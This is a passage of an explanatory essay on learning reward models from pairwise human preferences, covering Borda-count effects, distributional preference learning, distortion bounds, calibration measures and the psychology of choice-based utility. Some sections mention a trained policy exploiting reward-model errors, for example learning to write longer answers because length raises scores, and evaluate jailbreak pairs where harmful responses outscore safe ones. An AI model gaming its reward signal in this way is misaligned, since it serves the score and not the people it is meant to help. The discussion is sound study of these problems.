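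Siththaranjan and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons of pairs drawn uniformly at random from a finite set of responses. They also assume that the scores can take any values, with a penalty on large ones. A neural network fitted to one label per pair meets these conditions only roughly. If pairs aren't drawn uniformly, the ranking can depend on how often each response appears as an opponent, however many comparisons there are. Shirali and colleagues show this using an example with two equally common types of user and three responses.

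| Response | Utility for the first type | Utility for the second type | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

When responses 1 and 2 are equally common in the data, raising the share of response 3 from 2% to 4% moves response 1 above response 2. Response 2 has the higher average utility in both cases.

They found a similar effect with answers from 5,101 people to a Pew Research Center question about buying an electric car. They estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned towards neither party, then ranked the four possible answers, which ranged from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The Borda count put the third answer first, though no group liked it best. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward. A moderate change in how often each answer appeared as an alternative changed the Borda winner. The researchers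 selected this question and inferred the rewards from a choice model, so the example doesn't indicate how common such reversals are.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility if each response's utility equals its average plus a random deviation, and the deviations are independent and have the same distribution for every response. The difference between two deviations must also commonly fall near zero. In the Pell Grant example, the deviations don't have the same distribution, because opinions vary far more about answers that mention the grant than about other answers. No method that outputs one score per response can always recover the order of average utility from such comparisons.

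A response's Borda count is its average percentile across annotators, where each annotator's percentile is based on how she ranks the response among all the responses she might see. A response an annotator loves and one she mildly prefers to the rest can both be at her 99th percentile, so a very strong preference may count no more than a mild one.

### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose to detect hidden context by estimating a range of utilities for each response. They call this distributional preference learning. In the mean-and-variance version, a network gives each response a mean μ and a standard deviation *s*, and the probability of choosing A over B is

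Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(*s*_A² + *s*_B²))

This is Thurstone's law with unequal dispersions and no correlation. In the categorical version, the network instead assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced utility values. Both versions give *r*², the proportion of the variation in utility explained by differences between responses. A lower *r*² indicates more hidden context.

Their test case was HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. The researchers combined the two sets of labels without giving the network information about which set each label came from. For both versions of the model, *r*² was lower on the combined labels than on either set alone. The mean-and-variance version had an *r*² of 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the combination. The corresponding values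 for the categorical version were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

The researchers then scored pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The jailbreak rate in the next table is the share of these pairs in which the harmful response scored higher than the safe one. Helpfulness accuracy is the share of ordinary pairs in which the more helpful response scored higher. Cautious scoring uses the 1st percentile of a response's estimated utilities instead of the mean.

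| Labels and method | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, ordinary scores | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, ordinary scores | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Combined, ordinary scores | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Combined, mean-and-variance | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Combined, mean-and-variance, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Combined, categorical | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Combined, categorical, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

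Cautious scoring, which penalises responses on which the two sets of labels conflict, reduced the jailbreak rate. Learning a distribution did not reduce it by itself. The two sets also disagreed unusually sharply, because the annotators had received different instructions. With ordinary disagreement, a wide distribution could mean that people differ from one another or that each person is inconsistent, and single labels aren't enough to tell which. Both versions also draw the utilities of A and B independently, although the same annotator judges both and her tastes may affect both.

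### How far a policy can fall short

Gölz and colleagues ask how much average utility can be lost by learning from comparisons. Their measure, distortion, is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the learned policy, in the worst possible population. A distortion of 2 means that the policy may deliver only half of what was possible. With utilities between 0 and 1, let β be the reciprocal of the noise scale, so a larger β means more reliable choices. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

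(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

even with unlimited users and many possible responses. This is 1.08 when β is 1, 2.53 when β is 5 and 5.0 when β is 10.

The proof uses a population in which β is 5 and 2.5% of users get a utility of 1 from response A and 0 from every other response. The remaining users get 0 from A and 0.01 from each of the others. The minority almost always chooses A, while the majority is nearly indifferent and chooses against A only slightly more than half the time. These effects cancel, so votes split evenly in every comparison and the data don't distinguish A from the other responses. Yet A's average utility is about 0.025, roughly 2.5 times the average of about 0.01 for each of the others.

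Nash learning from human feedback, which works from pairwise probabilities without scores, achieves this bound exactly. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats in a head-to-head vote. RLHF can do worse. If there is no limit on how far the policy may move from its starting point, RLHF's distortion is at least about β for large β and at most the square of the bound above. With a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially in β. In the example that proves this, nearly all the comparisons of A and B are with a third response that the policy can hardly ever produce. Matching those comparisons approximately leads the reward model to misorder A and B, the only responses the policy can realistically choose between.

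That example requires a mismatch between the responses annotators see and those the starting policy writes. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes a later analysis by Oko and colleagues in which distortion grows only in proportion to β, rather than exponentially, when both responses in each comparison come independently from the starting policy and the developer caps extreme rewards.

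These are worst cases, and the losses on real preferences may be much smaller. Brodkey and colleagues took 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as utilities and simulated one comparison per person, with everyone choosing the coffee they had rated higher. The theoretical bound is infinite for such noiseless choices, but the distortion of Nash learning averaged 1.28 for the worst-off of six overlapping groups. A method that could serve different coffees to different groups reduced this to 1.08. The experiment assumes that one person's rating of 4 is worth the same as another's, and a choice among four coffees has much lower stakes than medical advice.

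Shirali and colleagues show that developers can partly correct DPO towards average reward if they know which comparisons came from the same person, with as few as two comparisons per person.

### The case for counting votes

A defender of vote shares could deny that average utility is the right standard. A group that has to choose one rule for everybody often gives each person one vote, regardless of how strongly they feel. This avoids comparing units of utility between people and limits the influence of anyone with extreme preferences. On this view, a 60% vote for A is a reason to choose A, and the 10 units on the other side don't count. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that it could be quite dangerous to cater to people with the most extreme preferences. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses the shares themselves as the target, which suits policies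 meant to reproduce a range of opinion. It calculates them from the votes of at least two annotators per response, though in one of its datasets the voters are reward models.

This argument supports counting votes, but not necessarily by fitting Bradley-Terry scores. In the example with three responses, A beat each rival by 60% to 40%, but the fitted scores put B first. B can be defended as a compromise, since nobody ranks it last, but voters can also gain under the Borda count by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who prefer A pretended to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall from 70% to 40% and A would come first.

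The argument is also strongest when everyone must receive the same response. If a chatbot had data on each user's preferences, it could give A to the 60% who prefer it and B to the other 40%. Shirali and colleagues suggest that a single policy may still be preferable where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

The vote share also depends on who votes. Annotators are usually people a company has hired, or customers who happened to give feedback, and they may prefer different responses than the people affected by the results. In the Pell Grant example, even a perfectly accurate vote share would be the share among a mostly wealthy group of students.

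## Calibration: whether the predicted probabilities are accurate

A reward model's choice probabilities may be inaccurate, whoever the annotators are. A single comparison can't show whether they are, because a 0.73 chance of A beating B may be accurate even if the annotator picks B. A developer can instead take all the pairs where the model gave one option about a 0.73 chance of winning and count how often annotators chose that option. If they chose it about 73% of the time, and predictions match results equally well at every other level, the model is calibrated.

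### Measuring calibration error

Developers usually test calibration on comparisons kept out of training. They list the higher-scoring response in each pair first, so that every predicted probability is at least 0.5, and sort the pairs into bins by probability. The table shows results for an invented model and 1,000 pairs.

| Average prediction in the bin | Pairs | Share that went the predicted way | Gap |
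|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 300 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| 0.65 | 250 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| 0.75 | 200 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 0.85 | 150 | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighting each bin by its share of the pairs. Here it is 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.11 = 0.045. The model is overconfident, since its probabilities are too far from 0.5 in every bin.

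Preference datasets often store the chosen response first. If a developer then bins the predicted probability that the first response is preferred, the observed share of pairs in which it is preferred will be 100% in every bin. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating how uncertain a reward model is, avoids this by counting each pair in both orders, once as a win and once as a loss. The dataset in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) always lists the preferred item second, so the paper's calibration diagrams cover only half the range from 0 to 1.

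A useless model can have a perfect ECE. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), a paper about models that score steps of reasoning, points out that the error is zero for a predictor that always returns the dataset's average. When each pair appears in both orders, that average is 0.5, so always predicting 0.5 gives an ECE of zero. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), doesn't have this fault. Always predicting 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25. The model in the table has a better (lower) score of about 0.22, although its ECE is worse.

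### One label or many annotators' votes

A model can be calibrated on single labels but wrong about the vote share for every pair. Suppose 90% of annotators would choose the first response in half the pairs, and annotators would split evenly on the other half. A model that gives 0.7 to every pair is calibrated, because 70% of labels favor the first response, but it is off by 20 percentage points for every pair. With one label per pair, the developer would notice this only if she thought to separate the two kinds of pair. With ten labels per pair, she could compare the prediction with each pair's observed vote share, though that share would have a standard error of 9 to 16 points.

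Most benchmarks for reward models report accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. Accuracy depends only on which score is higher, so it doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities are calibrated. For example, multiplying every score by ten leaves accuracy unchanged but changes a choice probability of 0.73 to 0.99995.

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) found in *Calibrated Preference Learning* that better-calibrated reward models tended to be more accurate, though the correlation was imperfect. They measured the calibration of the Bradley-Terry reward models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. They converted each model's four scores into Plackett-Luce probabilities of being the best and computed the ECE with ten bins. (Their printed formula divides the raw scores,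 which can be negative, so they presumably exponentiated them first.) The correlation was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that in the last two areas a small slip can make an answer entirely wrong, so a model's confidence tracks correctness less well.

### Measurements on reward models

Anthropic's paper *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) includes an early calibration check, which plots how often people preferred the higher-scoring response at each size of score difference. For reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons, these frequencies closely matched the predicted probabilities. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident. The test comparisons resembled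 the training data, which is the easiest case for calibration.

*RewardUQ* trained four types of reward model on about 62,000 UltraFeedback comparisons, starting from language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. It then tested them on less familiar data from RewardBench, a separate benchmark covering chat, safety and reasoning. The ECE was mostly below 0.10. This is less reassuring than it looks, partly because the researchers had preferred training settings with an ECE of at most 0.05 on held-out UltraFeedback data, so these were not typical reward models. The smaller models also gave many pairs a probability near 0.5, where a low ECE is easy to achieve, and were slightly overconfident when their probabilities were further from 0.5.

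Both benchmarks mark one response as correct or better. They therefore test whether the predicted probability accurately gives the chance that the higher-scoring response matches the label, but they don't show how many annotators would agree.

Thies and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears on whether a single score per item is the problem. They used two datasets of people's rankings, one of 15 films and the other of six German political parties. A method that trained a separate classifier for each pair of items gave the best-calibrated pairwise probabilities. They then treated those probabilities as Bradley-Terry probabilities and fitted one strength per item, but the resulting model was poorly calibrated. This may be the same difficulty as with the three responses whose vote shares no scores could reproduce, since adjusting accurate probabilities to fit a single scale can make them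 inaccurate.

A reward model that is calibrated on a fixed dataset may also be miscalibrated on the responses of a policy trained on its scores. Suppose the model predicts, for each pair in a large group, that people will choose the first response with probability 0.8. In half of the pairs, the first response scores higher mainly because it is longer, and people choose it 70% of the time. In the other half they choose it 90% of the time, so the model is calibrated over the whole group. Reinforcement learning then teaches the policy to write longer answers. Once length is the main reason for nearly all of the policy's higher scores, people choose the responses given 0.8 only about 70% of the time. Neither *RewardUQ* nor Thies and colleagues measured calibration after reinforcement learning.

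*CHARM* (2025) offers indirect evidence that the source of a response matters. It used a reward model to score many chatbots' answers to the same instructions, then compared the win rates between chatbots implied by those scores with the win rates implied by Chatbot Arena's Elo ratings (on the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons). The reward model overvalued some chatbots. A correction learned from two chatbots' responses brought the scores closer to human preferences, including for two chatbots that weren't used to learn it. But these were existing systems, and a policy trained to maximise the scores would have more opportunity to exploit errors in them.

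Some papers use "calibrated" in a different sense. In *InfAlign* (2024), a calibrated score equals a response's rank among the responses that the starting policy generates for the same prompt. The researchers used a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data to score 100 responses to each of ten prompts, and for most prompts the scores deviated significantly from the ranks. A reward model whose scores differ from these ranks could still give perfectly accurate choice probabilities.

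### Overconfidence and its repair

Maximum likelihood training favors accurate probabilities, but a flexible network trained on one label per pair can keep lowering its training loss by enlarging every score difference, even if its predictions for new pairs don't improve.

Suppose a model picks the right response in 73% of new pairs. If it gives its pick a probability of 0.73 each time, its average loss is 0.58. If it gives 0.99 instead, its accuracy is the same but its average loss rises to 1.25, much worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving each response a probability of 0.5. Early stopping and penalties counteract this overconfidence, but too much of either leaves the model underconfident.

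A developer can also correct the probabilities after training. Temperature scaling divides every score difference by a constant *T*, chosen to minimise the loss on held-out comparisons, so the choice probability becomes σ(*d*/*T*). In the example, the best *T* is 4.6, which turns 0.99 into 0.73. Temperature scaling only changes the unit of the scores, so it can't correct their order or relative spacing. A single *T* also can't correct a model that is overconfident about medical questions and underconfident about cooking.

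Platt scaling adds a second constant, giving σ(*ad* + *b*). *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on ordinary conversations with chatbots, fitted *a* and *b* on half of a benchmark and measured an ECE below 3% on the other half. Both halves came from the same benchmark, so the result doesn't show that the correction would work elsewhere. For a Bradley-Terry model, *b* should be zero, since otherwise the probabilities of A over B and B over A would not add up to 1.

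Training with label smoothing prevents extreme probabilities but makes an otherwise accurate model underconfident. With labels of 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0, a model with unlimited data learns 0.05 + 0.9*p* rather than the true choice probability *p*, so a true 0.73 becomes 0.71 and a true 0.99 becomes 0.94. A developer can reverse the formula to recover *p* if the model has learned the smoothed probabilities accurately, but a model trained on few comparisons may not have.

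### Accurate probabilities and inaccurate scores

Reinforcement learning uses the scores, and an error in a predicted probability changes the score difference far more when the probability is near 0 or 1 than when it is near 0.5. For example, predicting 0.509 when the true probability is 0.500 and predicting 0.999 when it is 0.990 both count as errors of 0.009 in the ECE, but the first adds 0.04 to the score difference and the second adds 2.3. With ten bins, the highest bin covers probabilities from 0.9 to 1, so it groups together all score differences above 2.2.

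Thies and colleagues doubt that anyone would care whether an unlikely ranking of ten items has a probability of 0.00001 or 0.00002. A developer who trains on log odds might, because doubling so small a probability raises the log odds by about 0.69. Thies and colleagues suggest measuring relative error, for example with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the true probabilities are 0.500 and 0.99 and the predictions are 0.509 and 0.999, both predictions are off by 0.009, but the divergence is nearly 90 times as large for the second. Changing the measure doesn't make up for limited data, though. In 1,000 comparisons, we would expect about ten upsets if the true probability is 0.99 and one if it is 0.999.

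Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, work out how errors near 0 and 1 affect pairs that nobody has compared. Let *p* be the probability of choosing A over C, and *q* the probability of choosing C over B. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds of A over B are the product of the other two odds, and a small change in *p* changes the probability of A over B by this many times as much:

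*q*(1 − *q*) / (*p* + *q* − 2*pq* − 1)²

In the paper's example, the probability *p* that A beats C is 0.99 and the probability *q* that C beats B is 0.02, so both A and B nearly always beat C. A small change in *p* then changes the predicted probability that A beats B by about 22 times as much. If a trained model puts *p* at 0.9801, it gives A a 0.50 probability of beating B. If it puts *p* at 0.9999, the paper's formula gives 0.995 (the paper prints 0.96). Two reward models that differ by two percentage points on an easy pair can therefore differ by about 50 points on a hard one.

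They prove that the factor has no upper limit under any smooth, symmetric link whose probabilities approach 0 and 1 only as the score difference becomes infinite. For Bradley-Terry, they also calculate that if every combination of *p* and *q* were equally likely, the factor would exceed 2 in about 7% of cases and 10 in about 0.3%. Large factors may be more common in real datasets, because developers often pair a good response with an obviously bad one. However, extreme probabilities produce a large factor only when A and B both nearly always beat C or both nearly always lose to it, so that two large score differences almost cancel.

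The sensitivity comes partly from the data. With 1,000 comparisons of A with C and 1,000 of B with C, the estimate for A over B would depend on about ten wins for C in the first set and 20 in the second. Its 95% interval would be about 0.48 to 0.81. A thousand direct comparisons of A with B would narrow the interval to between 0.64 and 0.70, which supports Sun, Shen and Ton's advice to compare closely matched responses.

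### Uncertain scores and random choices

A probability of 0.5 can mean that annotators have compared A and B 1,000 times and split evenly, or that nobody has compared them at all. The first case shows aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness that remains however much data one collects, and the second shows epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. According to *RewardUQ*, the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry model accounts for the aleatoric uncertainty in the choice, and any uncertainty about the scores is epistemic.

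The posterior of a Bayesian Bradley-Terry model, which is the distribution of plausible scores, distinguishes a lack of comparisons from an even split among them. Suppose each score has a normal prior with mean zero and variance 1. With no comparisons, the probability of choosing A over B could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.94. After 1,000 comparisons split evenly between A and B, the range is 0.47 to 0.53. The best single prediction is 0.5 in both cases, but more labels would help much only in the first. Jayasinghe and colleagues use such distributions to calculate how likely an item is to hold each place in the ranking, and to decide which pair to show the judges next.

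Averaging over the posterior also reduces overconfidence where data are scarce. If the estimated score difference is 2, the logistic function gives a choice probability of 0.88. If the posterior for that difference is normal with a standard deviation of 2, the average choice probability is only about 0.78. Temperature scaling would also reduce confidence in predictions for well-studied pairs.

Computing an exact posterior is impractical for a large neural network, so developers approximate it. *RewardUQ* tested one method that trains 20 small networks on the same language model's representation of each response and uses the spread of their scores to measure uncertainty. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, each plus or minus 0.4, the score difference lies between 0.2 and 1.8. The predicted probability of choosing A over B is then 0.73, with bounds of 0.55 and 0.86.

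The spread of scores across networks can overstate their disagreement, because the scores for each prompt include a free constant. One network might give A and B scores of 2 and 1 while another gives 12 and 11. Both predict the same probability of choosing A, but their scores for each response differ by 10. *RewardUQ* adds a penalty that keeps scores centred on zero. A developer could also measure the spread of the score differences, which the constant doesn't affect. Checking the bounds on a probability is harder than checking the probability itself, because bounds of 0 and 1 always contain the true value. *RewardUQ* therefore also counts how often a model is confident and right, and how often it is confident and wrong. It found no method that was best in every setting.

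*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a method that resembles the categorical version of distributional preference learning. A language model gives each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9, and the probability of choosing A over B is the probability that A's rating is higher. If A is certain to get a 7, and B is equally likely to get a 5 or a 9, both have an average rating of 7, and each wins half the time. A single score would not show that B's rating is uncertain. Ties count for neither response, so the probabilities of choosing A and of choosing B can add up to less than 1.

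Comparisons alone don't tie a rating of 7 to any level of quality. The researchers therefore added labels of "good", "normal" and "bad", and trained the model to rate good responses 7 to 9 and bad ones 1 to 3. They then grouped the ratings into these three levels and measured the ECE on RewardBench. It was 26.7% for the original language model, 10.6% after training on comparisons and 5.2% with the added labels. The test measures whether the model predicts the right level of quality rather than the right choice frequency, and it doesn't include a Bradley-Terry model for comparison.

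The paper interprets a wide distribution of ratings as low confidence, and suggests that a distribution with two peaks can capture disagreement between annotators. As with distributional preference learning, the width alone doesn't show whether annotators disagree with each other or are inconsistent themselves, or whether the training data had too few similar responses. The width also depends on the training objective, which rewards moving the ratings of chosen responses towards 9 and those of rejected ones towards 1. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would help to identify a shortage of data, because it should reduce the uncertainty caused by the shortage but not the disagreement between annotators.

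## Preference strength: when choice probabilities can measure it

Suppose that a model's choice probabilities are accurate and describe a single person, who chooses A over B with probability 0.73 and B over C with probability 0.88. The gap between B and C seems larger for her than the gap between A and B, but many economists of the 1930s would have rejected this conclusion because they held that choices reveal only the order of a person's preferences. *Choice-based cardinal utility* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016) quotes R. G. D. Allen, who argued in 1935 that we can learn how strong preferences are only by examining our own minds or asking other people about theirs. An older idea from psychology suggests that choices can also reveal the strength of preferences, as long as the choices vary.

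### Fechner's argument

In the nineteenth century, Gustav Fechner founded psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli. Later psychologists measured differences in sensation by how often people notice them. If people notice that 105 grams is heavier than 100 grams as often as they notice that 210 grams is heavier than 200, the two differences in sensation count as equal under this approach, even though the second is twice as large in grams.

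Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, applied the same reasoning to preferences. The argument has three premises:

- For every pair of items, a person has a stable probability of choosing the first.
- This probability depends only on the difference in utility between the two items.
- A larger difference in utility gives a higher probability.

If all three are true, sorting pairs by choice probability also sorts them by difference in utility. With P(a, b) for the probability that she chooses a over b, and u for utility,

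P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d)

Since 0.88 is larger than 0.73, the gap between B and C is the larger one. Any link function that always increases, not just the logistic, gives the same order. But reading u as a measure of preference strength also requires assuming that the utility behind her choices reflects how much better she finds one item than another.

A psychologist can compare a scale of perceived heaviness with weights in grams, but preferences have no such physical scale. Davidson and Marschak therefore asked which patterns of choice probabilities would allow a utility function that measures preference strength to exist.

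### Building a scale without assuming a link

The main requirement is the quadruple condition. For any four items, if P(a, b) is at least P(c, d), then P(a, c) must be at least P(b, d). The condition must hold if choices follow utility differences, because adding u(b) − u(c) to both sides of u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) gives u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d).

Davidson and Marschak's theorem establishes the converse for a sufficiently rich set of items. If the quadruple condition holds, a utility function exists, and only its zero point and unit are arbitrary. One could construct it like this:

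1. Pick two items, a₀ and a₁, such that the person chooses a₁ over a₀ with probability 0.6. Give them utilities of 0 and 1.
2. Find an item a₂ that she chooses over a₁ with probability 0.6, then an item a₃ that she chooses over a₂ with probability 0.6, and so on. Give these items utilities of 2, 3 and so on.
3. For smaller units, find an item m for which P(a₁, m) equals P(m, a₀), and give it a utility of 0.5. Divide the resulting gaps in the same way.

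The quadruple condition ensures that a gap of two units has the same choice probability everywhere on the scale. Since she chooses a₃ over a₂ as often as she chooses a₁ over a₀, she must also choose a₃ over a₁ as often as she chooses a₂ over a₀. Bradley-Terry would make that probability 0.69 and a linear link would make it 0.70, but the theorem allows any value between 0.6 and 1. Her choices determine the value, and her choice probabilities for gaps of one, two and three units are the link function's values at those gaps. Starting from a different pair of items changes only the zero point and the unit.

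The theorem needs continuity conditions because the construction works only if the necessary items exist. Davidson and Marschak assume that there is an item midway between any two others. They also assume that one can divide the gap between any two items into equal steps so small that the choice probability for each step is arbitrarily close to one half. Finally, they assume that if a person chooses c over d more reliably than a over b, some item slightly worse than c still beats d at least as reliably as a beats b.

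Gerard Debreu used a different continuity condition in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958). Ryan (2015), in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, states that if P(a, b) is at least π and P(a, c) is at most π, then there is an item e for which P(a, e) is exactly π. Together with the quadruple condition, this guarantees that a utility function exists.

When a dataset has only a few items, the choice probabilities are consistent with a much wider range of utilities. Suppose we know only that a person chooses A over B with probability 0.73, B over C with probability 0.88 and A over C with probability 0.95. If we set C's utility to 0 and A's to 1, B's can be anything between 0.5 and 1, because the probabilities establish only that the gap between B and C is larger than the gap between A and B. The Bradley-Terry scores of 2, 1 and −1 put B at 0.67, but that precision comes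 from assuming the logistic function. More items would narrow the range by adding more gaps to compare.

Baccelli and Mongin add that even the full theorem fixes the spacing only once we decide to represent choices by differences. Replacing each utility u with e^u, the same step that turns Bradley-Terry's scores into strengths, gives a scale on which the same choices depend on ratios. Choice probabilities cannot show that differences are the right form and ratios the wrong one. Someone who wants to add up improvements has a reason to use differences, but that reason comes from how they plan to use the scale.

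### Davidson and Marschak's experiment

To test the theory, Davidson and Marschak first offered people the same pair of wagers repeatedly. In this pilot study, participants almost always repeated their choices, apparently because they remembered them, so nearly every estimated probability was 0 or 1. In the main experiment, the researchers therefore never showed anyone the same pair twice. As a result, they couldn't estimate any single choice probability and had to look for patterns across related choices.

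The participants were 17 students from an introductory logic class at Stanford. Each made 319 choices over three sessions, starting with a stake of $2.00. The researchers played 107 of the chosen wagers for real money, and the students didn't know in advance which ones would count. Each wager had two outcomes, decided by rolling a die with one nonsense syllable, such as ZOJ, on three faces and another, such as ZEJ, on the other three. According to Baccelli and Mongin, people in earlier work had seemed to prefer betting on one side of a fair coin, and the nonsense syllables avoided this.

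One card offered a choice between two wagers. The first either won 24 cents or lost 6 cents, and the second won either 13 cents or 5 cents. Both are worth 9 cents on average. If the utility of such a wager is the average of the utilities of its two outcomes, a student who chooses the first wager values the step from 13 to 24 cents more than the step from −6 to 5 cents. Two related cards compared each of these steps with the step from 31 to 38 cents. A student's answers could therefore form a cycle, in which one step is worth more than a second, the second more than the third, and the third more than the first.

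Each student faced 76 sets of three cards that compared utility gaps in this way, and another 76 that compared three wagers with one another. Davidson and Marschak counted the cycles and, for comparison, calculated how many to expect under each of three hypotheses. They assumed that every combination of probabilities a hypothesis allowed was equally likely.

| Hypothesis or result | Share of sets with a cycle |
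|---|---|
| No restriction on the probabilities | 25.0% |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | 18.8% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | 13.8% |
| Observed when comparing wagers | 10.4% |
| Observed when comparing utility gaps | 10.7% |

Using a rule with a 10% error rate, they accepted strong transitivity for 15 of the 17 students on each kind of set. They also considered whether simpler habits could explain the results. When a student's first two choices in a set left a cycle possible, the theory predicted that her third choice would avoid it. This prediction was correct 81.6% of the time, compared with 72.2% for predicting that she would choose the wager with the higher average payoff and 69.0% for predicting from her general taste for large or small risks.

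The results also support the premise that smaller differences produce less reliable choices. When the average payoffs on all three cards differed by half a cent or less, 20.3% of responses formed a cycle, compared with 9.3% for all other sets.

The results are much weaker evidence for the quadruple condition, which Davidson and Marschak did not test directly. That condition implies strong transitivity, but strong transitivity does not imply the condition. The number of cycles is also a poor test of strong transitivity. If someone chooses *a* over *b* and *b* over *c* with probability 0.95 each, but *a* over *c* with probability only 0.90, she violates strong transitivity, but her choices would form a cycle only about 9% of the time, less often than the students' did. The experiment makes purely random choice implausible, but it doesn't show that a single scale of utility differences explains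 the choices.

The choice probabilities were also not entirely stable. The share of cycles fell from 13.4% in the first session to 10.5% in the second and 7.4% in the third, although no set of cards appeared twice. Davidson and Marschak suggest that the students learned to choose more consistently. Annotators who judge thousands of responses might change similarly, and a utility scale fitted to all their choices would then mix earlier and later habits.

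### When everyone makes the same choice

The argument can fail when people always choose the same option, as Davidson and Marschak's own example shows. A person offered 6 cents or 5 cents always takes the 6 cents, and a person offered $5,000 or nothing always takes the $5,000. Both choice probabilities are 1, so the formula makes the two differences in utility equal, a result Davidson and Marschak call "intuitively absurd".

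These choices also violate the quadruple condition. She would choose 5 cents over nothing with probability 1, and likewise 6 cents over nothing. Because these probabilities are equal, the condition requires her to choose 5 cents and 6 cents equally often when offered both, but she always takes 6. Any ceiling on the probabilities causes the same problem. Ryan gives an example in which choice probabilities rise with the difference in utility but stop at 0.75. They satisfy strong transitivity but violate the quadruple condition whenever two items of different value both reach the ceiling against a third.

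Whitfill and Slocum's example of a spelling error and dangerous medical advice is a modern version of the same problem, since almost all annotators agree about both. The frequencies might differ slightly, say 99.5% for one pair and 99.9% for the other, but lapses in attention could easily hide or reverse such a difference. Ryan reports related evidence that people choosing between gambles rarely pick one that is plainly worse in every respect, even when the loss from picking it would be small.

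One reply is to exclude pairs in which one item is always chosen. Psychologists had a rule that equally often noticed differences are equal "unless noticed always or never", and Davidson and Marschak considered adding a similar exception to their formula. This would have required a new theorem, which they did not attempt. Their theorem assumes that no item in the set is certain to beat another, so it can't cover a set that contains both accurate and dangerous medical advice. Excluding such pairs would leave a developer with no measure of the largest improvements.

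Intermediate items can sometimes solve this. Suppose a developer writes a series of medical answers, from accurate to dangerous, and annotators choose each answer over the next 70% of the time. If each step counts as one unit, a series of ten steps has a total gap of ten units. For the spelling error, she could compare the correct and misspelt versions with a different answer of similar quality. If annotators choose the correct version over that answer 52% of the time and the misspelt one 50% of the time, the correction is worth a small fraction of one unit. Under Bradley-Terry, the two gaps would be about 8.5 and 0.08, although the direct comparisons give the same choice rates.

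The developer would need about 5,000 comparisons of each version of the misspelt answer for a gap of 0.08 to be twice its standard error. One person could not make that many comparisons without remembering earlier choices, and pooling annotators' choices would introduce differences between people. The method doesn't work for plain sums of money, because people always choose the larger sum, even when the difference is one cent. Davidson and Marschak avoided this by comparing wagers of similar value, and mention an earlier experiment that used bundles of goods.

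### Similar items are easier to compare

Measuring a gap through intermediate items is reliable only if the total doesn't depend on which items the developer uses. Suppose she makes ten tiny corrections to a poem, one after another, and annotators notice each improvement 70% of the time. The total is ten units, the same as for the medical advice, although the last poem is barely better than the first. The steps look large because successive versions are nearly identical, which makes each change easy to see.

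Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo demonstrated this effect in 1969 with a task that has a correct answer. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon) describes how prisoners in Michigan saw pairs of rectangles and picked the one with the larger area. Two of the rectangles had equal areas but different shapes, and a third was slightly larger than both. The prisoners picked the larger rectangle 85% of the time when the other had a similar shape, but only 67% of the time when it had a different shape. The difference in area was the same in both cases, so the choice probability didn't depend only on that difference, contrary to the argument's second premise.

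The same thing happens when people choose between gambles. He and Natenzon describe an experiment in which researchers adjusted two lotteries for each of 21 students until the student chose each equally often. The first offered a larger prize and the second a better chance of winning. A third lottery was better than the second in both respects, and students chose it over the second 95% of the time but over the first only 78%. If choice probabilities depended only on utility differences, the first two lotteries would have had equal utility, and students would have chosen the third over each of them equally often.

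Differences in comparability can even reverse the order of the value gaps implied by choice probabilities. He and Natenzon cite a study of female túngara frogs, which choose mates by their calls. The frogs chose call B over call A in 63% of trials, A over C in 84%, and B over C in 69%. If these majorities reflect the order of the calls' value, B is better than A, which is better than C. The gap between B and C must then be larger than the gap between A and C, yet the frogs chose B over C less often than they chose A over C.

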